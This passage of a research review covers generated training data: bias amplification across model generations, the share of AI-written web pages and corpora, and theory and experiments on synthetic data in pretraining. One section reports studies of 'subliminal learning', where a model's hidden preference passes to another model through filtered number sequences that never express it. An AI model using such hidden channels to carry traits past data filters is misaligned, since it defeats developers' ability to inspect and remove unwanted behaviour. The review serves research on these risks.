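Most of this evidence concerns traits that the initial model largely lacked. Before the traits were planted, the two models in the SFT experiments scored about 2 and 4.5 points on hopelessness and a little over 20 on sycophancy. A restart pulls a planted trait back toward that low baseline, but it does not similarly lower a bias that the initial model already has. Two studies found that such biases grew without any preference data.

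In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In each of ten further rounds, they trained the model only on the previous model's versions of those articles. A classifier labeled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before any fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced set. The share reached 67.6% in the sixth round and then leveled off. Centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so the right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

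Part of the disagreement with Roe and colleagues is about how much a trait must grow to count as amplified. The two studies use different scales, but a rise from 53.7% to 67.6% is 13.9 points, just below their threshold.

The way the text was generated matters more, because Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which favors the most probable continuation. If a model gives a right-leaning phrase a probability of 60% and a left-leaning alternative 40%, choosing the more probable one produces the right-leaning phrase every time. The generation rule can therefore select for a political leaning even though nobody is choosing articles for their politics. The measurements from late rounds also deserve caution, because the text was largely incoherent by the tenth round and the classifier had been trained on real news.

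Human data reversed the trend in this experiment. When Wang and colleagues kept a tenth of the human articles in every round, or accumulated all earlier data, the right-leaning share in the tenth round was 42% or 43%. A second experiment began with only centrist articles. Keeping human articles preserved the quality of the text, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Every human article in that experiment came from a centrist outlet, so the model was moving toward its human data rather than exaggerating it.

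Wang and colleagues conclude that bias growth and model collapse have different mechanisms. They found that changes in 3,243 of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 correlated with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. This overlap is consistent with separate causes, but it does not identify separate sets of neurons responsible for bias growth and collapse.

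*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) is a better counterexample because it sampled text at random and included a control group. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. In one version, the model wrote new biographies from the first 30 tokens of the human ones. To measure bias, the researchers asked it to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. The overall accuracy gap was 13.2 percentage points after training on the human biographies.

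| Training after the first human round | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of human biographies, restarting each round | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Continuations of human biographies, same weights | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| New biographies based on three examples, restarting each round | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| New biographies based on three examples, same weights | 16.4 | 13.5 |

A model that kept training on the human biographies had a gap of 11 to 13 points, so continued training alone does not explain the increase. In the first row, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, and later models mostly inherited it. In the last row, the gap ended close to where it began, but by then the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had fallen to about chance.

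The individual gaps were very noisy. In the first row's experiment, the gap for nurses was 8 points in the third round, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. The evidence that generated biographies increase the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that the bias keeps growing.

The sampling temperature of 0.9 may account for some of the increase, because it makes likely words slightly more likely. If a model would refer to a nurse as "she" 80% of the time, sampling at 0.9 raises this to 82%. If each new model copied the previous model's output perfectly, five such rounds would raise it to 91%, even if no one preferred the stereotype.

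A theoretical result also suggests that a model's own biases behave differently from planted traits. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, treats successive models as Bayesian learners, which combine what they observe with prior assumptions. It proves that biases in those assumptions grow over repeated rounds, because every new learner shares them. In that case, restarting from the same initial model would remove what later rounds had added to the weights, but the initial model's biases would still affect every round.

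### Traits carried by unrelated data

Inheritance can also occur when the trait never appears in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning. They found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. If this happens widely, a developer can't be sure of removing a trait by deleting the text that expresses it.

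Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the channel is unreliable. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small added component. The component's size depends on a number called the rank. In Qwen, the preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

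Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given before a conversation starts. Without fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI results in the same way, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Roe and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 throughout, so Nief and colleagues' finding also raises the unanswered question of whether traits would persist, fade or grow in the same way if all the weights were trained. In any case, hidden transmission over one round is evidence of inheritance, but it does not establish that a trait gets stronger as it passes through several models.

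### Common ground with the selection view

The SFT and document experiments used sampled outputs without selecting the best ones. The mathematics of curation also predicts no systematic growth without such selection, so these results do not contradict the selection view. Traits grew reliably only when the newest model's answers always won the comparison, which is a very strong form of selection.

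The two views differ on whether selected text alone can pass a growing trait to a fresh model. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues it can, because each model reproduces the outputs that people kept, whatever its starting weights. The DPO experiments with restarts suggest that real training transfers much less of the trait. But Roe and colleagues did not test the setup closest to the theory, in which people or a reward model choose the best of several answers and a fresh model trains on the chosen answers.

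They advise companies that update a deployed model on user feedback to limit the number of preference runs that build on one another. They also recommend monitoring traits that raters tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. Their experiments, like the restaurant review example in the previous section, include no point at which users stop wanting more of a trait.

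## How much generated text is on the web and in training corpora

Some people fear that generated text will crowd out human text, while others expect developers to keep plenty of human text. Who is closer to the truth depends partly on how much of today's training data people still write. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, and every count described below is far lower than one early forecast for the web. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

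### A count of five million pages

The largest count is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, dated from January 2019 to August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. They estimate that about 24% of such pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited, which the rest of this section calls AI text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

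The 24% figure is a share of pages, not words. It includes pages that a person drafted and a model polished, so the share of purely generated text must be lower. But AI text is more common on long pages, which contribute more words to a training set. Visokay and colleagues found it on 30% of pages with 300 words or more and on 15% to 17% of shorter ones.

They also ranked websites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many well-linked sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central 90% of sites, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. The least central 99% of sites hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase in AI text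 since 2021.

The share varied just as much by language and domain. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov. A developer who trains mainly on text from universities, governments and well-known publishers would therefore take in much less AI text than one who samples the crawl evenly.

### Correcting for detector error

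All these figures depend on detectors, which are programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. If it flags a fraction $s$ of AI pages and a fraction $e$ of human pages, and the true share of AI pages is $\theta$, then the share of pages it flags is

$$f=\theta s+(1-\theta)\,e\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

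Suppose a detector catches 72.5% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. If 5% of pages are AI-generated, it flags 7.9% of all pages, and if 40% are, it flags 31.7%. An uncorrected count is therefore too high while AI text is rare and too low once it is common, which makes growth look slower than it is.

Visokay and colleagues estimated $e$ from the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text on the web, by treating every flag as a mistake. They checked this assumption by running Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 of those older pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that their main detector, an open version of Pangram, had flagged. They estimated $s$ from collections of text whose origin is known. A statistical model then estimated the error rates and the true share together, so that uncertainty about the detectors widens the range around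 the result. They weighted each group of pages by its actual number in the crawl because they had oversampled central sites.

The resulting range, from 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably still too narrow. It allows for only modest differences between the test collections and the web, and for some groups of pages the correction is large:

- On pages without English, the open Pangram model caught only 36% of the AI text in the test collection. An estimate of 17% therefore corresponds to flags on about 6% of pages. If the detector really catches half of the AI text in those languages, the true share is about 12%. The test texts came from models of around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the validation data covered.
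- On pages that mix English with another language, a quarter of the total, the detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of the older pages. That is more than the 20.2% of such pages that the researchers believe contain AI text today. If the error rate has since shifted by one point, the estimate for this group is off by more than one point.

A second detector, Binoculars, was meant as an independent check on English and mixed pages. It compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. In the fitted model, it distinguished AI pages from human ones hardly better than chance, so the 24% figure depends almost entirely on the open Pangram model.

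### Why the counts differ

Figures from other recent studies range from 7% to 50%, mostly because the studies count different things. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The open Pangram model flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. It flagged 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

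Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new websites. They sampled English websites for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the oldest copy of each page in the Internet Archive. By the end of that period, a commercial version of Pangram classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The highest figure comes from Graphite, the marketing firm where Druck and Smith work. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and listicles. The share that was mainly AI text reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

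*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole websites. It labeled a site as generated if models had written most of its prose with little human input, judging from 15 pages per site. Sites whose text a person wrote and a model polished did not count. Of 117,069 English sites in Common Crawl snapshots since 2020, 7.3% were generated. Among sites that first appeared in the archive in early 2026, the share was 20.9%.

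| Study | What it counts | Share with AI text | Corrects for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages of some length, any language, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% | No |
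| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Only for false flags |
| He and Govindan | English sites, mostly generated, 2020–2026 | 7% | No |

The biggest difference is between estimates for all pages and estimates for new ones. A snapshot of the web contains many pages from before 2022, which dilute the share of AI text. This dilution may not explain the whole gap between the two Pew figures. If older pages contained no AI text and the dated pages were typical, only 29% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot would be from after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random selection. If they are more often blog posts and articles, as seems likely, 35% is too high for new pages in general.

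The same distinction helps reconcile Graphite's plateau with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found. Suppose new pages replace a fifth of the snapshot each year, and half of the new pages contain AI text. Starting from 11%, roughly the level in January 2025, the overall share would rise by nearly 8 points in the first year, even though the share among new pages is flat. Growth would slow to about 5 points a year by the time the overall share reached 24%. If growth doesn't slow, AI text must be spreading to kinds of pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shop and company pages, or replacing older text on existing pages.

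The disagreement over English pages is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues and the Pew researchers used the same open detector on pages from neighboring months of the same archive, but Visokay and colleagues arrived at 32.8% and Pew at 10%. Correcting for detector errors would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%, assuming the detector catches 72.5% of AI text and has the 1% false positive rate Pew found on pages from before ChatGPT. Page length may explain more of the difference, because Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of captures with too little usable text. If none of those contained AI text, the share among all English pages would be about 19%, still almost twice Pew's figure.

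The rest may come from how the two teams used the detector. Pew chose a cut-off to match the results of a commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues used a looser one, which flagged 4.5% of the older English pages and presumably catches more lightly edited text. They also removed menus and other boilerplate first, and leaving that text in can hide a generated article. Running both methods on the same pages would show which of these differences matters. Until someone does, the share of English pages with AI text could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

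Detectors may also be missing more text as models improve. He and Govindan found that the generated share of new sites peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and then dipped, and they suspect that their detector, Binoculars, was missing text from newer models. In September 2026 they made 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their method recognized none of them as generated. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The commercial detector Pangram did recognize the Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. They therefore present their figures as lower bounds.

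None of these studies covers the whole web. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers, so most social media is missing. The studies' minimum text lengths also exclude individual comments and reviews.

### How the writing has changed

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about what AI text does to the web. For each belief, they calculated a measure for every monthly sample and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text.

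They found support for two of the beliefs. As AI text spread, pages became more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more of them had a positive tone (a correlation of 0.56). On a scale where identical pages score 1, the average similarity between two AI pages was 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages, although any two pages still had little in common. The average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high for AI pages.

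They found no significant change in the other four measures: factual errors, similarity of style, links to other sites, and repetitiveness as measured by how well the text compresses. In a survey of American adults, however, 83% agreed that individual writing styles were giving way to a uniform voice, and 75% agreed that they were encountering more false information.

In the first section's terms, greater similarity is a loss of variety, and the more positive tone is a shift in the typical output. Neither measure can detect the loss of rare content. The correlations compare trends over only 33 months, so anything else that changed steadily in that period would also correlate with AI text. Part of the effect may come from who uses AI. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of generated sites and 60% of the others. Sales pages are cheerful and resemble one another whether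 people or AI write them, so some of the change in tone may be due to more marketing.

The negative results are weak evidence as well. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, in the expected direction. The style measure was also crude. It compared which three-character sequences appeared at the start of each page, so it would barely register a habit such as "it's not just X, it's Y".

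Bestvater and colleagues counted such habits directly, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Half-year | Em dashes | Words typical of AI, such as "delve" | "Not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Second half of 2023 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| First half of 2025 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| First half of 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

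Most of the increase in words typical of AI text and in the "not just" construction happened during 2023, while em dash use hardly changed until 2025 and then nearly doubled. These features have become more common even though overall stylistic variety has not measurably fallen. The increase could come from more people publishing AI text on the web, so it is not evidence of amplification.

### From the crawl to the corpus

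A web crawl affects training only through the text that developers keep from it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few cases that outsiders can examine. The Allen Institute for AI released the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models with their training data and the code used to prepare it.

Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. Ettinger and colleagues call this "natural data", meaning that the developers did not generate it for training. A web page counts as natural even if a language model wrote its text.

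How much AI text such a corpus contains depends on the age of its crawls. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that if a developer sampled equally from every snapshot between January 2019 and the end of 2024, about 3% of the pages would contain AI text. Extending the period to August 2026 raises this to about 6%. Human text therefore still dominates any corpus that draws on many years of crawls, as the accumulation theory assumes. A developer who used only the newest snapshot would get four times as much AI text as one who used them all.

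The preparation steps would change these shares, but few would remove generated pages:

1. **Extracting text and identifying the language.** These steps remove menus, broken pages and unwanted languages. Generated articles pass as easily as human ones.
2. **Rule-based quality filters.** He and Govindan used the filter from Dolma, the series of corpora to which Olmo 3's training data belong. It rejects text with heavy repetition, too few common words or too many bullet points. About 85% of the English pages that were long enough passed, and every page that they used to identify the 8,526 generated sites had passed it.
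3. **Deduplication.** This removes copies, but a model words each article afresh. He and Govindan found 18 generated sites with the same advertising account and over 290,000 posts between them, each site covering one narrow subject. Deduplication can even raise the share of AI text. An old page that appears in dozens of snapshots shrinks to a single copy, while a page from last month had only one copy to begin with.
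4. **Choosing and repeating documents.** Olmo 3's developers balanced the sources and repeated text they judged to be of high quality. The effect on AI text depends on whether the quality scores favor it, a question for a later section.

None of these steps checks who wrote a page. Trusting websites with a long history would not reliably keep out generated text either. A study by He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites, and on 14% of them the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. Randomly shuffling the dates produced the same pattern on only 1% of sites. Other generated sites used abandoned addresses, including one that had belonged to a former nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies. Using only text captured before November 2022 would exclude nearly all AI text, but the model would then learn nothing from the web about later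 events.

Olmo 3's developers also added generated text on purpose. After pretraining, they trained the model on 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. This data combined the best pretraining documents with mathematics and code problems, instruction data and thinking traces, which are the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents and reused some of the midtraining data. Even if every token in both stages were generated, they would make up only about 3.5% of the larger model's training up to that point. They probably affect the model more than this share suggests, because they come last and target the skills that developers care about most.

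Human data still make up most of the text in pretraining corpora, at least those that outsiders can examine, but not most of the post-training data that shape how a model answers. The supervised examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 include generated ones with long thinking traces, and the preference data consist of model outputs by design. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to matter little in post-training, because developers already rely mostly on newly generated data or on feedback from test environments. If the fourth view is right that preference training is the main source of amplification, the composition of the web matters less than the choices developers make in post-training.

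### What an audit would have to measure

Even developers who publish a model's weights often keep its pretraining and midtraining data private, as Ettinger and colleagues complain. Olmo 3 is an exception. For most widely used models, outsiders therefore don't know which crawls the developer used, whether it tried to remove AI text, how often it repeated each source, or how much text it generated for training. They can't infer this from counts of AI text on the web, because a developer's training data can easily contain much more or much less AI text than the crawl.

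An audit could answer these questions without publishing the data. The auditor would sample each training stage separately, drawing random documents in proportion to how often the model saw them, so a document repeated five times counts five times. The developer would disclose which documents it had generated itself, and the auditor would estimate the AI share of the others with a detector. As in the work of Visokay and colleagues, the auditor would use documents from before 2022 to measure how often the detector is wrong on this corpus. Comparing samples from before and after each filter would show which steps remove AI text and which concentrate it.

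A sample of 10,000 documents would have a sampling error of less than one percentage point. Running 1,320 pages through the commercial Pangram detector cost He and Govindan about $100, so 10,000 would cost less than $1,000. Detector error would be a bigger source of uncertainty, and the auditor would need test texts from the latest models in every major language in the corpus to measure it.

An overall percentage would still not describe the rare subjects and languages that matter most on the first view. A corpus with 5% AI text on average could have 60% on a subject that few people write about, or in a language with few websites. The auditor would have to take extra samples from these small groups and report both the number and the share of human documents in each. Anyone could already do this for Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute released both the 9 trillion tokens it started with and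 the final mix.

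## Whether a small share of generated data harms large models

By the estimates above, AI text makes up a few percent of a corpus drawn from many years of web crawls, and developers add more on purpose. Two theoretical papers led by Elvis Dohmatob of Meta suggest that generated data can limit the gains from larger training sets, and the second suggests that a share as small as one in 1,000 can do so. But researchers who trained language models from scratch on data with known shares of generated text have mostly found no harm from moderate shares of well-made text, and often a benefit.

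### Training data without a tail

Under the usual scaling laws, test error falls as a power of the amount of data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, work out how these laws change when generated data lack a tail. They assume that the $i$-th most common item, which may be a word, fact or skill, has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Their simplest model is a lookup table that is right on every item in its training data and wrong on all others. Its error falls slowly as data grow, because most new samples repeat items it already has.

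If the $T$ training samples are all generated and include nothing beyond rank $k$, the error is roughly

$$E\approx T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More data shrinks only the first term. With $\beta=1.5$ and $k=10{,}000$, the second term is 0.01, and the first falls to 0.01 at a million samples. The formula leaves out constant factors. Summing the item probabilities directly gives a floor of 0.77% and the errors in this table.

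| Training samples | All human | All generated | 99% generated, 1% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 0.77% | 0.76% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.77% | 0.70% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.77% | 0.44% |
| 10 billion | 0.04% | 0.77% | 0.20% |

The cut-off can come from generation settings that discard unlikely tokens, but it also arises without them. A generator trained on $T_0$ human samples learns items up to a rank of about $T_0^{1/\beta}$, or 10,000 for a million samples. The floor is therefore about the same as the generator's own error. A lower sampling temperature thins the tail instead of cutting it off, so error keeps falling, but more slowly.

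The last column shows how human data end the plateau. If people supply a fraction $\pi$ of the samples, error starts falling again after about $k^\beta/\pi$ samples, which is 100 million here. From then on, the generated samples contribute almost nothing, and training on a billion mixed samples works no better than training on only the ten million human samples among them.

In this model, a small share of generated data does very little damage, because adding it is at worst equivalent to losing the human samples it replaces. If 1% of a large corpus is generated, the error is at most 0.3% higher, in relative terms, than with human data alone. At 24% generated, the error is at most 10% higher, and at 90% it is at most a little more than double. A developer with far fewer human samples than the generator had can even lower the error by adding the generator's output, until the error reaches the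 plateau.

Dohmatob and colleagues also consider adding human data about rare items only. This removes the floor if the human data start right where the generated data stop. If they start deeper in the tail, a floor remains, but it can be lower. In the example above, human data on everything beyond rank 20,000 would lower it from 0.77% to 0.22%, so calling such data "worthless", as Dohmatob and colleagues do, is too harsh for finite cases.

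They tested the theory on two tasks. In the first, a transformer learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When they trained another model only on its answers, adding data stopped helping, and the new model couldn't produce some divisors that the first could. In the second, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia, then on passages whose last 32 tokens the previous model had written. More data helped less with each round, but mixing in 2% of the original passages greatly reduced the problem.

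A small share of human data can prevent the harm from generated data only if every item has one correct answer. Ordinary text can continue in many ways, and a generator gives those continuations somewhat different probabilities than people do. A model trained on a fixed mixture of human and generated text learns a blend of the two sets of probabilities. As Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge, the model's error then cannot fall below the difference between that blend and human text, however much data there is.

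### A fixed error in one example per thousand

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, calculate that limit for linear regression. Human examples follow the true relationship $w_1$, and generated examples follow a slightly wrong one, $w_2$. Both kinds have the same distribution of inputs and count equally in the fit. If a fraction $p$ of the examples is generated, a least-squares fit to unlimited data gives the average of the two relationships:

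$$\hat w=(1-p)\,w_1+p\,w_2=w_1+p\,(w_2-w_1)$$

The error is therefore $p$ times the difference between $w_2$ and $w_1$, and its square is $p^2$ times the squared difference. With $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, where $d$ is much smaller than $n$, the expected test error is about

$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the answers of $w_1$ and $w_2$. The first term vanishes as the amount of data grows, but the second does not.

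Suppose $d=100$ and $\sigma^2=c^2=1$. If one in 10 examples is generated, the floor is 0.01 and accounts for half of the error at 10,000 examples. If one in 100 is generated, the floor is 0.0001 and reaches half of the error at a million examples. If one in 1,000 is generated, the floor is 0.000001 and reaches half at 100 million.

The published abstract of *Strong Model Collapse* says that a generated share of 1 in 1,000 can be enough to stop larger training sets from improving performance. The 2024 preprint gave 1 in 100. In the paper's formula, any fixed share above zero leaves a floor on the error, so neither number is a threshold. The result concerns whether improvement ever stops, and for a share as small as 1 in 1,000, the floor could be so low that no developer would notice it.

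The result depends most on the assumption that $c^2$ stays fixed while the training set grows. This would be reasonable for a batch of old web text from a weak model, but less so if better generators keep replacing earlier ones. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) instead assumes that generators are unbiased, so the only error comes from finite samples. It still finds collapse when all the data are generated, but when real and generated data are mixed, the outcome depends on how much generated data the developer adds.

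The regression also always gives generated examples full weight. If developers could identify these examples and give them less weight, the best weight would fall toward zero as human data accumulated, because more human data reduce the sampling error but not the generator's error. The error floor would then disappear, but the generated examples would no longer be useful. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that weighting is not a general remedy. They also tried relabeling the generated examples with each new model's predictions. When half the data were human, error fell at the normal rate again, but the model was consistently worse than one fitted to the human half alone.

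A linear regression also cannot learn one relationship for human examples and another for generated ones when nothing in the inputs distinguishes them. A language model often can, because the first few words of a quiz or textbook chapter usually show its format. A large model could therefore learn how such text continues without changing its predictions for a forum post. Generated text that closely imitates ordinary web pages provides fewer of these cues.

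### When a larger model helps

Dohmatob and colleagues studied model size using a common stand-in for a neural network, which passes the inputs through $m$ random features and fits only the weights on those features. Generated data that differed substantially from human data harmed larger models more, up to the interpolation threshold, where $m$ equals the number of examples and the model can fit each one exactly. Beyond that threshold, the harm can shrink as models get larger, but it doesn't disappear. In a simulation with 450 human and 50 generated examples, the largest models performed best when the generated data were good, while medium-sized models performed best when the generated data were poor.

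They looked for the same effects in GPT-2 models trained on BabiStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by the model Mixtral, so even the "real" data were generated. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters wrote the generated versions, which made up between 0.1% and 100% of the training data. Even moderate amounts of this generated text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the slowdown to become a plateau eventually but didn't observe one, so the experiment doesn't confirm the claim about one in 1,000.

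Among models trained only on generated stories, deeper ones had lower loss below about 10 billion tokens, while shallower ones did better above 30 billion. Dohmatob and colleagues connect this reversal to the interpolation threshold. The connection is loose, since 10 billion tokens is already about 50 per parameter for the largest model. If it holds, today's large models may be on the unfavorable side of the threshold, because developers usually train them on many more tokens than they have parameters.

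### Pretraining on measured mixtures

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. The human data were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Mistral-7B generated three kinds of text from these pages: rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from outlines based on the pages. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text, including books, scientific papers and film subtitles.

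| Generated text | All generated, compared with all crawl text | Mixed with crawl text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style rewrites | No clear advantage, and worse for larger models | Better at 33% and 67% | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | No clear advantage, and worse for larger models | Better at 33% and 67% | About 50% in small runs, falling toward 30% |
| Textbook chapters | Notably worse | At 33%, better after about 20 billion tokens; at 67%, worse | Under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

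At the larger data budgets, models trained on data that was one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on crawl text alone. The mixtures tested included some with only 0.5%, 1% and 2% generated text, and the best share of generated text was always below half.

These results are relevant to small shares even where the experiments used large ones. In the regression formula, the floor grows with the square of the share, so 33% generated text should do about 1,000 times as much damage as 1%. If a model still improves when a third of its corpus is rephrased text, any fixed error in that text must be small or outweighed by the text's benefits.

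The textbook results fit the predictions of model collapse poorly, although Kang and colleagues say they match. In the theory, a fixed error matters most when data are plentiful, because sampling error no longer hides it. But the textbook mixture did worst with little data and overtook the crawl text as the data budget grew. However, at a constant 50 billion tokens, the mixture's advantage seemed to shrink as models got larger, which gives their claim some support.

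They also used fitted scaling curves to estimate the loss that each mixture would reach with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture had a lower estimated loss than crawl text alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the curves come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and a curve fitted before a plateau begins cannot reveal the plateau.

The kind of generated text matters at least as much as the amount. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half the tokens came from human web pages chosen for educational quality, and half came from rewrites of such pages by Gemma 3 1B. The table gives the average score on 12 benchmarks, out of 100.

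| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Educational web pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best human web corpus tested | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages of extracted facts | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as math problems with solutions | 15.3 |

The benchmarks include math problems and questions about tables, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. Models this small normally have low scores overall. Using a larger generator, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, to write the rewrites brought no further improvement, with a score of 14.8 on the math version. Kang and colleagues also found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion.

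Generated text can also help when human text is scarce. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model. Repeating the human text under carefully tuned settings gave a loss of 3.55. Adding up to 32 rephrased versions of each document lowered it to 3.41, the same improvement that 48% more human data would have given. The gains flattened out at around 32 versions, as we would expect if the rephrasing model had little left to add.

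Poor generated text harmed small language models in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026). The models trained on Wikipedia text mixed with continuations by DistilGPT-2, a reduced version of GPT-2, sampled at temperature 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. Their loss on human text was higher than that of models trained on human text alone, especially when the generated share was large. When models trained on generated text first and human text second, good generated text improved the final model, but poor text left it worse even after the human data.

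Developers already train much larger models on such mixtures. The general pretraining corpus of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, combines human text with altered web pages and with problems and solutions that models wrote from scratch. But a model of this size has no counterpart trained only on human data, so we can't determine from it how the generated data harmed or helped.

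### Why the experiments do not refute the theory

Nearly all the beneficial text came from generators that had probably trained on far more human text than the new models did. *A Tale of Tails* implies that such text should help, because it passes on knowledge missing from the new model's data. Under the same theory, the text should start to do harm once the new model has enough human data to surpass the generator. None of these experiments clearly reached that stage. They also covered only one round of generation and training, so they don't show what happens when the improved models become the next generators.

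Rephrasing has another advantage over free generation: each rewrite starts from a human page, so an obscure fact can survive even if the generator would never have produced it unprompted. Textbook chapters written from an outline depend much more on what the generator knows. This may explain why they did worse, though Kang and colleagues did not test this.

The effect of generated data also depends on the quality of the human text it replaces. Unfiltered crawl text includes product listings and broken pages, and rewriting these in clear English could improve a training set, as careful filtering does. A developer who replaced good human text with generated text would have less to gain.

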